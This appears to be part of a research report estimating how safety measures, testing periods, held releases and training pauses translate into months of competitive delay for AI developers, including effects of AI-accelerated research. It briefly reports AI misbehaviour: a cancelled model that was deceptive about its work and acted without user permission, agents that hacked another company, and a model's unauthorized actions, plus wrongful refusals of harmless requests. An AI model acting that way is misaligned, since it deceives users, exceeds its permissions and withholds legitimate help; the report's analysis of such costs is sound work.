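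Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall in prices, using the posted prices of 3,208 models. After adjusting for quality, the price per token (the small pieces of text that models read and write) fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about half. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use many more tokens. Roodman and Bye probably found a faster fall partly because they follow only the cheapest model at each score. Gundlach and colleagues also found slower falls when they included poor-value models. Zhu's figure is also uncertain, since leaving out benchmarks that models may have seen in training changes it by 0.49 log points.

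| Estimate | Fall in price per year | Delay from doubling the compute per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, scores just reached | 75× | 1.9 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, highest science scores | 31× | 2.4 months |
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13× | 3.2 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, typical range | 5× to 10× | 5.2 to 3.6 months |
| Roodman and Bye, scores reached two years earlier | 4.7× | 5.4 months |
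| Gundlach and colleagues, better algorithms only | 3× | 7.6 months |
| Zhu, price per token | 2.1× | 11.4 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, lowest science scores | 1.7× | 15.7 months |

The 13-fold figure probably makes the delay look too short, because prices fall for reasons that don't reduce the compute a model uses. When competition forces a company to accept a smaller profit, its safe model still needs twice as much compute per answer. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that investors may also be subsidising prices. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove the effect of profits by looking at open-weight models, which any company can run and sell. Their prices fell about 4.6-fold a year. Cheaper hardware explained part of this, and better algorithms explained the remaining factor of about three. At 4.6-fold a year, doubling the compute per answer causes a delay of 5.5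 months.

If chips are scarce, capacity matters more than price. A developer that doubles its compute per answer can serve only half as many requests with the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If the developer's own capacity grew at that rate, it would also need 5.5 months to serve as many requests as before.

### One loss converted three ways

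Suppose a safety measure lowers a model's ECI score by 3 points. According to Epoch AI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the ECI was new. At that rate, losing 3 points shortens the time horizon by 0.6 of a doubling, or about 34 percent.

The extra compute takes more steps to estimate:

1. Three points is 2.6 months of progress at the frontier. In that time, the best log-odds on GPQA Diamond rose by 0.21, which is the difference between scores of about 76 and 80 percent.
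2. Among the models that gave the best value for money, Gundlach and colleagues found that log-odds rose by 0.57 when the natural logarithm of the price rose by one.
3. Gaining 0.21 therefore requires spending e^(0.21/0.57) times as much, or about 46 percent more per answer.

The same calculation gives 43 percent for the mathematics problems and 34 percent for a software engineering test. These figures come from comparing different models, so they are only a rough guide to what one model would gain from more compute.

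| Measure | Size of the loss | Rate of progress | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 3 points | 14 points a year | 2.6 months |
| ECI | 3 points | 6 points a year | 6.0 months |
| Time horizon | 34% shorter | doubles every 7 months | 4.2 months |
| Time horizon | 34% shorter | doubles every 131 days | 2.6 months |
| Time horizon | 34% shorter | doubles every 89 days | 1.8 months |
| Cost of restoring it | 46% more compute | price falls 13× a year | 1.8 months |
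| Cost of restoring it | 46% more compute | price falls 5.3× a year, as for GPQA Diamond | 2.7 months |
| Cost of restoring it | 46% more compute | price falls 2.1× a year | 6.2 months |

Each measure can give about 2.6 months, but the agreement is weak confirmation because the calculations share data. The figure of 5 points per doubling came from comparing the ECI with METR's results, and the estimate of extra compute started from 2.6 months of progress on the ECI. Most of the spread in the table comes from the choice of rate.

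A real loss would probably affect some abilities more than others, which would also make the capability measures disagree. The ECI reduces a model's abilities to one number, but models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that uses images. If a safety measure mainly weakened a model's cybersecurity skills, the model's time horizon would probably fall by more than its ECI score suggests, because METR's tasks include cybersecurity.

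The conversion through cost gives the time until a developer can sell the same performance at the same price, which matters most when customers choose between similar models. In a race to be first to a new capability, the ECI or the time horizon is more relevant. Falling prices show how quickly existing abilities get cheaper, while the cost of running the best available model has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues.

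A developer should also avoid counting the same loss twice. If using 46 percent more compute per answer fully restores the score, there is no performance loss left to convert. If extra compute can't restore the score, the developer can't use the amount of extra compute to convert the loss into months.

### Refusals and other losses that benchmarks miss

A model that wrongly refuses harmless requests is less useful, but its benchmark scores may hardly change. Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers refused an extra 0.38 percent of harmless requests. If they had refused the same proportion of benchmark questions at random, a score of 80 percent would have fallen by 0.3 points, which is about a week of progress on GPQA Diamond.

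Wrongful refusals affect some users more than others. If a safeguard mostly blocks questions about viruses, most people will never notice it, but a virologist may find the model useless for much of their work. Running the model for longer won't help, and a more capable model with the same safeguard may refuse the same questions. For the virologist, the delay lasts until the developer changes the safeguard or a rival offers an equally good model without it. A developer should record wrongful refusals separately for each kind of user, because an average delay across all users, expressed in months, would hide most of the harm.

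Benchmarks can also miss a decline in the quality of ordinary work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its staff's work, and none of them, not even the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard it expects of employees. METR has found that AI agents do substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. If safety training made a model's reports vaguer or its code harder to maintain, automatic scores might not fall. A developer could look for such a loss by asking people to compare work from the two versions without telling them which is which.

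### When safety training improves a model

Some losses disappear with better training methods. OpenAI removed most of the first InstructGPT's losses on standard tests by mixing some of the original training text into the later training, as *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* describes. A developer that converts a loss into months before trying such a fix will overestimate the lasting delay.

Alignment training can also raise benchmark scores, in which case the formulas give a negative delay. A gain of one ECI point is an advance of about 0.9 months. The small InstructGPT model that people preferred to GPT-3 is a more extreme example. If compute per answer is proportional to the number of parameters, it did better with about 135 times less compute. If prices fall 13-fold a year, that is an advance of nearly two years. People compared the models on the kinds of requests that OpenAI's users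 made, so their preference doesn't mean that the small model had all of GPT-3's abilities.

A performance gain, like a tax, affects the delay only if rivals don't share it. Suppose instruction training raises a model's ECI score by 2 points and a safety filter lowers it by 3. The developer is then 1 point, or 0.9 months, behind a rival that does neither, but 3 points, or 2.6 months, behind a commercial rival that would do the instruction training anyway and skip the filter.

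## Converting testing periods and held releases into months

A month of safety testing can delay a developer by anything from nothing to well over a month, depending on how the company uses its other staff, chips and models in the meantime. Testing time therefore has to be converted into delay, even though both are measured in months.

### Is the testing on the critical path?

The *critical path* is the chain of steps that determines when a project finishes, so a delay to any of them delays the whole project. Suppose that after training ends, engineers need five weeks to get a model running cheaply enough to sell, while other staff spend four weeks testing it for safety. The testing adds no delay, because the model couldn't have gone on sale sooner anyway. If the testing took seven weeks, it would add two weeks.

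A developer can keep some tests from delaying a release by starting them before training ends. Anthropic saves snapshots of a model during training, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview discusses the behaviour of early snapshots as well as the final one. Only tests that need the finished model have to wait.

Testing can also take longer than planned, because a developer that finds a serious fault has to fix it and test again. If a month of testing has a one in five chance of revealing a fault that takes two months to fix, the expected delay is 1.4 months.

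### Does the next model wait?

Suppose two developers with equal resources and methods start on the same day and each need six months to build a generation of models. The careful one adds a month of testing to each generation. The table shows the month each model comes out.

| Generation | Rival | Careful developer, next model doesn't wait | Careful developer, next model waits | Lag if it waits |
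|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 1 month |
| 2 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 2 months |
| 3 | 18 | 19 | 21 | 3 months |
| 4 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 4 months |
| 5 | 30 | 31 | 35 | 5 months |
| 6 | 36 | 37 | 42 | 6 months |

If work on the next model goes ahead during testing, the lag stays at one month. If that work waits until testing ends, each generation takes seven months instead of six, and the lag grows by a month each time, much as it does when a tax slows the growth of compute. After three years, the careful developer's newest model is its fifth, which came out five months after the rival's fifth. Counting unfinished work, the careful developer gets through 5.14 generations in 36 months. The rival took 30.9 months to get that far, so the lag is 5.1 months.

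Often only part of the testing delays the next model. If testing takes T months and the next model waits for w of them, generation n comes out T + (n − 1) × w months late. With a month of testing and a wait of one week, the fifth generation is 1.9 months late, compared with five months if each model waited for all of the previous model's testing.

Training of the next model might wait for the tests to finish because the same people run both, or because the next model will learn from the held model's outputs. A developer can check whether this is happening by comparing the start dates of its training runs. If the gap between them has grown by the length of the tests, training is waiting.

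Waiting for testing causes a longer total delay when generations are short. If a generation takes two months and testing adds one, a developer that always finishes testing before starting the next model is 12 months behind after three years. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart in 2026, although work on the two versions probably overlapped.

### Can the company use the model in the meantime?

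A company that holds a model back from customers may still use it for its own research. If so, the hold delays sales but not the next model. If researchers can't use it either, they carry on with the previous model and lose only the extra speed that the new one would have given them. Suppose the new model makes research 10 percent faster. Work that takes 30 days with the previous model would take about 27 days with the new one, so a 30-day ban on internal use delays research by about three days. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the same ban delays it by 15 days.

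The same calculation applies to an experimental rule that Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude remain once AI begins to improve itself.

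Six waits of 14 days cause a delay of 84 days only if capability research stops completely during each wait. If research continues and each new model makes it 10 percent faster than the last, the total delay is about eight days. If each new model doubles the speed, the total is 42 days.

### Does lost revenue reduce later compute?

Holding a release can delay a developer by more than the length of the hold if the developer pays for chips out of sales. Suppose a one-month hold costs 5 percent of a year's revenue, and the developer's compute is 5 percent lower from then on. When compute grows 4.5-fold a year, making up that shortfall takes 12 days, so the total delay is about 1.4 months. If investors or lenders cover the loss, the delay is just the one month.

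Holding back a release can also speed up research for a while, because chips that would have served the new model's users can run experiments instead. A developer that is already short of chips may not lose much revenue either, because it couldn't have served many more customers.

### GPT-4, the first Claude and a shorter pipeline

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, about seven months later. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before the launch, partly because it worried that releasing the model would make other companies race and lower their safety standards.

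Not all of this time was an alignment tax. Fortune (2023) described the six months as fine-tuning for ease of use as well as safety. One commenter in the forum discussion *GPT-4′s release was delayed by ~8 months* suspected that people were counting as delay the ordinary time needed to make a raw model useful, and that safety tests ran during that same time.

According to Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, OpenAI had cut its alignment training from nine months for GPT-3 to about three. If GPT-4 also needed three months of this training before anyone would pay for it, the extra safety work delayed it by at most four months.

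Leike expected that developers would need AI to help evaluate models' work once people struggled to judge it. The tools for doing this well were still in development, so alignment training could take longer again.

Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for longer. It trained the model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to *Core views on AI safety* (2023). OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, nearly a year after training the first version. Amodei later said that Anthropic had wanted to avoid starting an arms race, and NDTV reports that the company lost its lead in the market because of the decision.

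Anthropic says it held Claude back until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The hold didn't necessarily slow Anthropic's research, though, because its staff had the model throughout.

### Claude Mythos, February to June 2026

Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether an early version of Claude Mythos Preview might damage the company's own systems before giving its staff wide access to the model. This was the company's first such review. Staff began using the model on 24 February 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally, because its skill at finding security flaws could help attackers as well as defenders.

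Instead, Anthropic gave access to partners working on cyber defence. Its *Project Glasswing* lists companies such as Apple and Microsoft, and mentions over 40 other organisations. Google, a direct competitor, was also a partner, although the terms allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that pass requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. General release came 105 days, or about three and a half months, after first internal use. That is an upper limit on the delay, because the early version that staff received in February would have needed more work anyway. Counting from 7 April, when Anthropic had finished testing Mythos Preview, gives 63 days, or about two months.

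Even the shorter figure may include time Anthropic spent on ordinary improvements. The version it released in June was comparable to or somewhat stronger than Mythos Preview, at less than half the price. Anthropic was also short of chips. It initially included Fable 5 in its subscription plans for only two weeks, and planned to restore it when it had enough capacity. With a costlier model in April, it might have had to restrict access even without safety concerns.

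OpenAI released GPT-5.5 during the hold, but Fable 5 still set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index when it came out. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 and its less restricted version also ranked first on another broad index, from Artificial Analysis. Anthropic had kept its lead in capability and had been developing its next models during the hold.

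Anthropic lost time in the market by holding the release. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If the lead was six months in February, a hold of three and a half months left two and a half months of it when most customers could first use the model. As far as Anthropic's published account shows, the hold delayed its research by one day.

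The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports that the US government froze Anthropic's top models, but not OpenAI's, days after the June release. Anthropic later restored access. The freeze also put Anthropic behind OpenAI in the market, but it shouldn't count towards the alignment tax because Anthropic didn't choose it.

### GPT-6 Astra and the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

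OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after finding that the model's hacking skills might reach the "critical" level in the company's safety rules. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI opened the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and promised wider access within days. The staged release itself therefore delayed access for most customers by only days, although OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

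OpenAI had planned to launch the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but cancelled the release on 28 September. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was also more deceptive about what it had done and sometimes pushed ahead without asking the user's permission. OpenAI chose to work on the safety of later models rather than repair this one.

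Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, 17 to 47 days after the planned launch, depending on which day in October the launch would have been. If GPT-6.2 Astra is at least as capable as the cancelled model and would have come out on the same date anyway, the cancellation caused no lasting lag, and customers just used GPT-6 Astra for a few more weeks.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so OpenAI had to compete with it using an older model for eight days. OpenAI may not have been behind during that time. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) gives OpenAI's results on a test of professional work, where GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 more than Fable 5.2. The older model, GPT-6 Astra, was therefore about level with Fable 5.2 on this test. However, OpenAI chose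 the test, and Fable's score leaves out nine tasks.

### When research stops too

OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some training in 2026, which can delay the next model directly. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training in some environments to install live monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its models. That pause lasted several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

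OpenAI's pause probably delayed it by at most two weeks, and by less if its chips ran other experiments in the meantime. The lag also depends on which rival a company is compared with. If Anthropic's pause lasted four weeks, and both its pause and OpenAI's two-week pause stopped everything on the company's critical path, Anthropic fell two weeks behind OpenAI but four weeks behind a company that never paused.

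OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models again in September, the week before it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. This pause may have delayed OpenAI's later models more than the cancellation did.

At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it would take six more weeks to improve the safeguards on its latest frontier model, and longer if it is not satisfied by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It has also limited its employees' use of the model. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra 13 days earlier, so Anthropic's first loss is likely to be in the market.

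How much research time Anthropic loses depends on how strictly it limits internal use of the new model. If the model would make research 10 percent faster and nobody could use it for six weeks, Anthropic would lose about four days. The reported limits are looser, since some internal use continues.

### How a miscounted delay shows up

The most common mistake is probably comparing one company's internal date with another's public date. In October 2026, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. GLM's lag was about four months if measured from Fable 5's release in June, but more than seven if measured from February, when Anthropic's staff first had Mythos. The second figure overstates GLM's lag in developing the ability, because its developer must also have had the model for some time before releasing it. Both dates should be internal when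 the race is to develop a capability, and public when it is for customers.

A company's "safety delay" probably includes ordinary product work if it covers the whole time between the end of training and release. Longer delays often have several causes. In June 2025, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years because its researchers had made an unexpected advance, according to Business Today's *OpenAI delays release of open-source AI model* (2025). In July, it postponed the model again to run more safety tests. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched a rival open model, Kimi K2, the same day, according to Samaa TV. OpenAI released its model in August, about two months later than first planned, but safety accounted for less than one of those months.

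Adding up overlapping delays also overstates the total. If a company holds back a finished model for six weeks and pauses training for three of those weeks, its customers wait six weeks for that model, not nine, because the pause affects the next model.

A company's planned release date is also a weak starting point, since plans slip for many reasons. The date when everything except the safety work was ready is better. Anyone who has that date for several models in a row can check the conversion. If the lag grows with each generation, the delay to one model has also been holding up the next.

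## How the conversion changes when AI speeds up AI research

The settings so far assume that algorithms improve at a steady rate. AI systems that write code and run experiments could raise that rate, which would shorten the delay from some taxes and lengthen it from others.

Suppose algorithms, which improve threefold a year in the modest setting, start to improve three times as fast. They then make three years' progress in one, so they improve 3 × 3 × 3 = 27-fold a year. If training compute still grows 4.5-fold a year, the growth rate of effective compute, in natural-log units per year, rises from 2.60 to 4.80. A developer that gives 20 percent of its training compute to safety is then 17 days behind its rival instead of 31.

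A calendar delay, by contrast, puts a developer further behind when growth is faster. In the modest setting, effective compute grows by a factor of 1.24 in a month, so a developer that waits a month for test results ends up with about 20 percent less than its rival. At the faster rate, the factor is 1.49 and the developer ends up with 33 percent less. As research speeds up, a developer therefore gains more by using extra compute to reduce waiting time, for example by running safety tests in parallel on more chips instead of one after another.

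The 17-day figure holds only if the tax doesn't slow research. If the developer takes the compute from the AI systems that do the research, the tax slows the research that made progress fast.

### When the tax slows the AI researchers

Suppose AI agents do all of a developer's research on a fixed stock of chips, and the developer gives a share s of those chips to safety while its rival gives none.

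1. At any given level of algorithms, the careful developer's agents are as good as its rival's were at that level, but it can run only 1 − s times as many.
2. Its algorithms therefore improve at (1 − s)^λ times the speed. As before, λ measures how much research output rises with research input.
3. Each step of progress takes (1 − s)^(−λ) times as long.
4. The factor is the same for every step, so it also applies to the total:

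time with the tax = time without it × (1 − s)^(−λ)

Doubling the number of agents makes research twice as fast if λ is 1, but only 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the "stepping-on-toes parameter" because, when it is below 1, researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. With a 20 percent tax, a surge of progress that would otherwise take 12 months takes 15 months if λ is 1 and 13.4 months if λ is 0.5.

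The table shows such a surge with λ = 1. Each step is an equal gain in algorithms, and each takes less time than the last because the previous gains made the agents better at research.

| Step | Rival's time for the step | Careful developer's time | Rival finishes in month | Careful developer finishes in month | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 months | 5.0 months | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 months |
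| 2 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 9.0 | 11.3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 13.1 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 11.5 | 14.4 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 12.0 | 15.0 | 3.0 |

The lag grows for as long as the surge lasts, and the capability gap grows much faster. In month 4, the careful developer is a fifth of a step behind. In month 12, its rival finishes the sixth step while the careful developer is less than halfway through the fourth. Under some plans, a leading developer would pause at this stage, before its rivals' progress gets so fast.

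If the developers are also adding chips, the lag is shorter, because the careful developer has more chips by the time it reaches the later steps. With compute growing 4.5-fold a year, a surge that takes the rival twelve months takes the careful developer 13.4 months if λ is 1 and 13.0 months if λ is 0.5.

The lag is also shorter if agents are only one input to research. Suppose agents and experiments contribute equally, and the tax reduces only the agents' compute. The exponent is then half of λ, so even with λ at 1 and no new chips, the surge takes 13.4 months instead of 15.

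A tax stated as an overhead t multiplies the time by (1 + t)^λ. If OpenAI's overhead of about 20 percent for safety monitoring applied to all the compute that runs its research agents, a twelve-month surge on a fixed stock of chips would take 14.4 months with λ at 1.

A restriction on one model usually reduces the available compute by less than it seems to, because researchers find other uses for the chips. In August 2026, OpenAI limited work with its Astra models to more secure research environments. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the chips assigned to those models in the training work it analysed fell by 59 percent in the week after the restriction. Chips assigned to other models rose by 17 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 percent. Research may have slowed by more than 2 percent, since the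 chips moved to other models, but 59 percent would be much too high for s.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

The surge in the table speeds up without new chips, and researchers disagree about whether this could happen. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls it "self-sustaining acceleration" and distinguishes it from full automation. AI could do all the research and still make slower and slower progress on a fixed stock of chips, because each better algorithm makes the agents more productive but leaves fewer easy discoveries.

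The *returns to software research*, r, measure the balance between these effects. They are the number of times the efficiency of software doubles, in the long run, when research input doubles. In the equation that Whitfill and colleagues use for algorithmic progress, r is λ/β. If AI agents supply the research input, and that input grows in proportion to A, the efficiency of their algorithms, then:

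growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

As algorithms improve, growth speeds up if r is above 1, meaning λ is larger than β, and slows down if r is below 1. With β at 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 21 percent longer than the last if r is 0.73, and 13 percent less time if r is 1.2. r is above 1 when a small improvement adds more to future research than the rising difficulty takes away. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that this threshold does not depend on a particular level of intelligence.

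The estimate of 0.73 for r came from comparing threefold algorithmic progress with 4.5-fold growth in compute, and it depends on both numbers. If algorithms improve twofold a year, r is 0.46, and if they improve 50-fold, it is 2.6, so Ho's range for algorithmic progress allows values of r on both sides of the threshold. If research compute grows only threefold a year, as OpenAI's spending suggests, threefold algorithmic progress makes r exactly 1.

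*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds two reasons to distrust estimates of r. First, the estimates measure how efficiently developers train models, but the number of agents a developer can run depends on how efficiently the models run, and nobody knows whether research improves both at the same rate. Second, the estimates come from years when compute was growing fast, so they may attribute to software some gains that needed larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues attributed 88 percent of the progress they could reconstruct to changes whose gains depended on larger training runs. If only the other 12 percent would continue on a fixed stock of chips, r would fall from 0.73 to about 0.09. That figure is probably too low, since models have kept improving while the largest known training runs have hardly grown.

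The main objection to self-sustaining acceleration is that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. Suppose labour has weight w in research, experiments have weight 1 − w, and better software makes only labour more productive. The threshold r must exceed for acceleration to sustain itself then rises from 1 to 1/w. If labour and experiments matter equally, r must exceed 2. If labour has a weight of 0.33, the figure Ho and Whitfill based on OpenAI's budget, r must exceed 3, which is above the top of Ho's estimated range.

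This calculation assumes that more labour can partly make up for fewer experiments, which holds in only one of the two versions of Whitfill and Wu's analysis. If labour can't make up for fewer experiments, extra agents add almost nothing without more chips, however large r is. Whitfill and Wu had little good data on research compute and wages, so their results don't settle which version is right.

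People who think the acceleration could sustain itself reply that agents could work around a shortage of chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists several ways they might do this. Agents might learn to predict large-scale results better from small experiments, or move to methods that need less compute. Some improvements may not need experiments at all. Software progress also reduces the compute each experiment needs, which may be the strongest reply. If an algorithm that halves the compute for training also halves the compute for every experiment, then software multiplies both inputs, and the threshold returns to 1. If useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models, much of that saving disappears.

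The objection matters less if AI earns enough money to pay for more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes this wider loop, in which higher output pays for more compute and data. This acceleration would start more slowly than one driven by software alone, because data centres and chip factories take time to build.

Whether the lag settles depends on the disputed value of r. If r is below 1 and chips keep growing 4.5-fold a year, the lag from a 20 percent tax on all research compute, including the agents' share, still eventually settles at the compute-only delay of 1.8 months. If r is above 1, the lag can keep growing, as it does in the table.

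Progress can be very fast even below the threshold. With r at 0.73, fully automated research and compute growing 4.5-fold a year, the same equation gives long-run algorithmic progress of nearly 60-fold a year. The logarithm of effective compute would then grow about twice as fast as in the modest setting. So a developer whose progress has doubled can't conclude that the acceleration would continue without more chips.

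### What AI agents could do in late 2026

In mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, according to the company's September report. The median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at list prices. People still set the priorities, and very little of what the agents wrote was planning. People also intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

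OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, gives newer figures. In October, agents completed an estimated 46 percent of delegated tasks of two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

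A doubling in the success rate is a long way from a doubling in the speed of progress. A rough conversion takes three steps:

1. Suppose agents did 46 percent of all research work and checking their results took no time. People would have 54 percent of the work left, so research labour would be 1.85 times as fast.
2. If labour and experiments contribute equally, algorithms would improve √1.85, or 1.36, times as fast.
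3. Training compute would grow no faster than before, so in the modest setting overall progress would be only 1.15 times as fast.

The true figure could be lower, because the 46 percent covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and checking the agents' work takes time. It could also be higher, because agents help with tasks they don't finish and run experiments that nobody would otherwise have time for. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agents' work, as compute and the tasks hardest to automate become bottlenecks.

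Anthropic's figures suggest a larger effect. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding was half of research work and the rest got no faster, a standard economic formula implies that researchers became √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. The last two steps above then give a 1.3-fold speedup in overall progress. The eightfold increase probably overstates the gain in coding, because AI tends to write longer code than people do and some of the new code is of little use.

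The most direct estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing researchers and studying internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

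Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the attribution to AI.

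The next table applies METR's range to the modest setting, assuming that compute still grows 4.5-fold a year and all the extra speed comes from algorithms.

| Overall progress | Algorithmic progress per year | Delay from giving up 20% of training compute | Growth in effective compute during a one-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 3× | 31 days | 1.24× |
| 1.3 times as fast | 6.5× | 24 days | 1.33× |
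| 1.4 times as fast | 8.5× | 22 days | 1.35× |
| 2 times as fast | 40× | 16 days | 1.54× |
| 3 times as fast | 550× | 10 days | 1.92× |

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If experiments matter as much as labour, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. This requirement rises over time because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra guesses that it is now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a productivity gain of about twelvefold. In the modest setting, algorithms have to improve 3.4 times as fast to double overall progress, so the requirement is already 11-fold at the start.

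Such a gain is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figures, unless Anthropic's agents are far better or the agents' help adds much more than the tasks they finish alone. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, accepts the doubling and warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes the acceleration compounds, which is disputed.

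In a late 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation for Anthropic's faster progress. OpenAI's progress on the ECI also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and agents were too weak then to be the cause. Anthropic's models show no such jump until late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same gain from large-scale reasoning training a year later. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but it attributes most of the current speed to AI, for reasons it could not publish.

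Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real research. Converting ECI scores into time horizons gives 26.7 hours at 80 percent reliability for frontier models in September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its researchers' tasks, which implies a figure of about 12 minutes. Part of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could complete. If more than a fifth of delegated tasks are impossible, no agent can reach 80 percent on the whole set. An agent that often fails can also still save time if its failures are easy to spot. Naam's comparison is therefore better evidence against the benchmark forecasts than against a moderate speed-up.

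OpenAI's pretraining loss suggests that its progress has sped up too. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) discusses the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The timing fits the rise of coding agents, but larger training runs or more code in the training data could also have lowered the loss.

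The evidence supports an overall speed-up from AI of roughly 1.2 to 1.8 times, with Anthropic probably nearer the top of that range than OpenAI. The upper figure attributes 80 percent of METR's estimated doubling to AI. The range is a judgement, because the lower figures are based on simple models and the upper one on evidence that METR couldn't publish.

The cause of the speed-up matters for a tax on the compute that runs research agents, but not for a tax on training runs alone, where the delay depends only on how fast effective compute grows. If nostalgebraist is right, a tax on the agents' compute has had little effect on progress so far, and Anthropic's scores should keep rising at about the present rate. If AI is driving the acceleration and the feedback is getting stronger, the scores should rise even faster over the next year, and a developer that cuts its agents' compute should fall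 further behind with each new model.

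## How long leads are and what tax each would cover

Researchers measure a lead by taking the follower's best model and finding how much earlier the leader first had one as good. For example, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 lagged by eight months. It performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly that much earlier.

The blogger scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. A leader needs the forward-looking gap to decide how large a tax it can bear, but that gap has to be forecast, so nearly all published figures are for the backward-looking gap. The two are equal only if both sides advance at the same steady pace.

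A follower's score usually falls between the scores of two of the leader's models. The weaker model's release date then gives an upper limit on the lag, and the stronger model's gives a lower limit. The lag can also be estimated by drawing a trend line through each side's scores and measuring the horizontal distance between the lines. This smooths out the jumps between releases, but it can hide a real change of pace.

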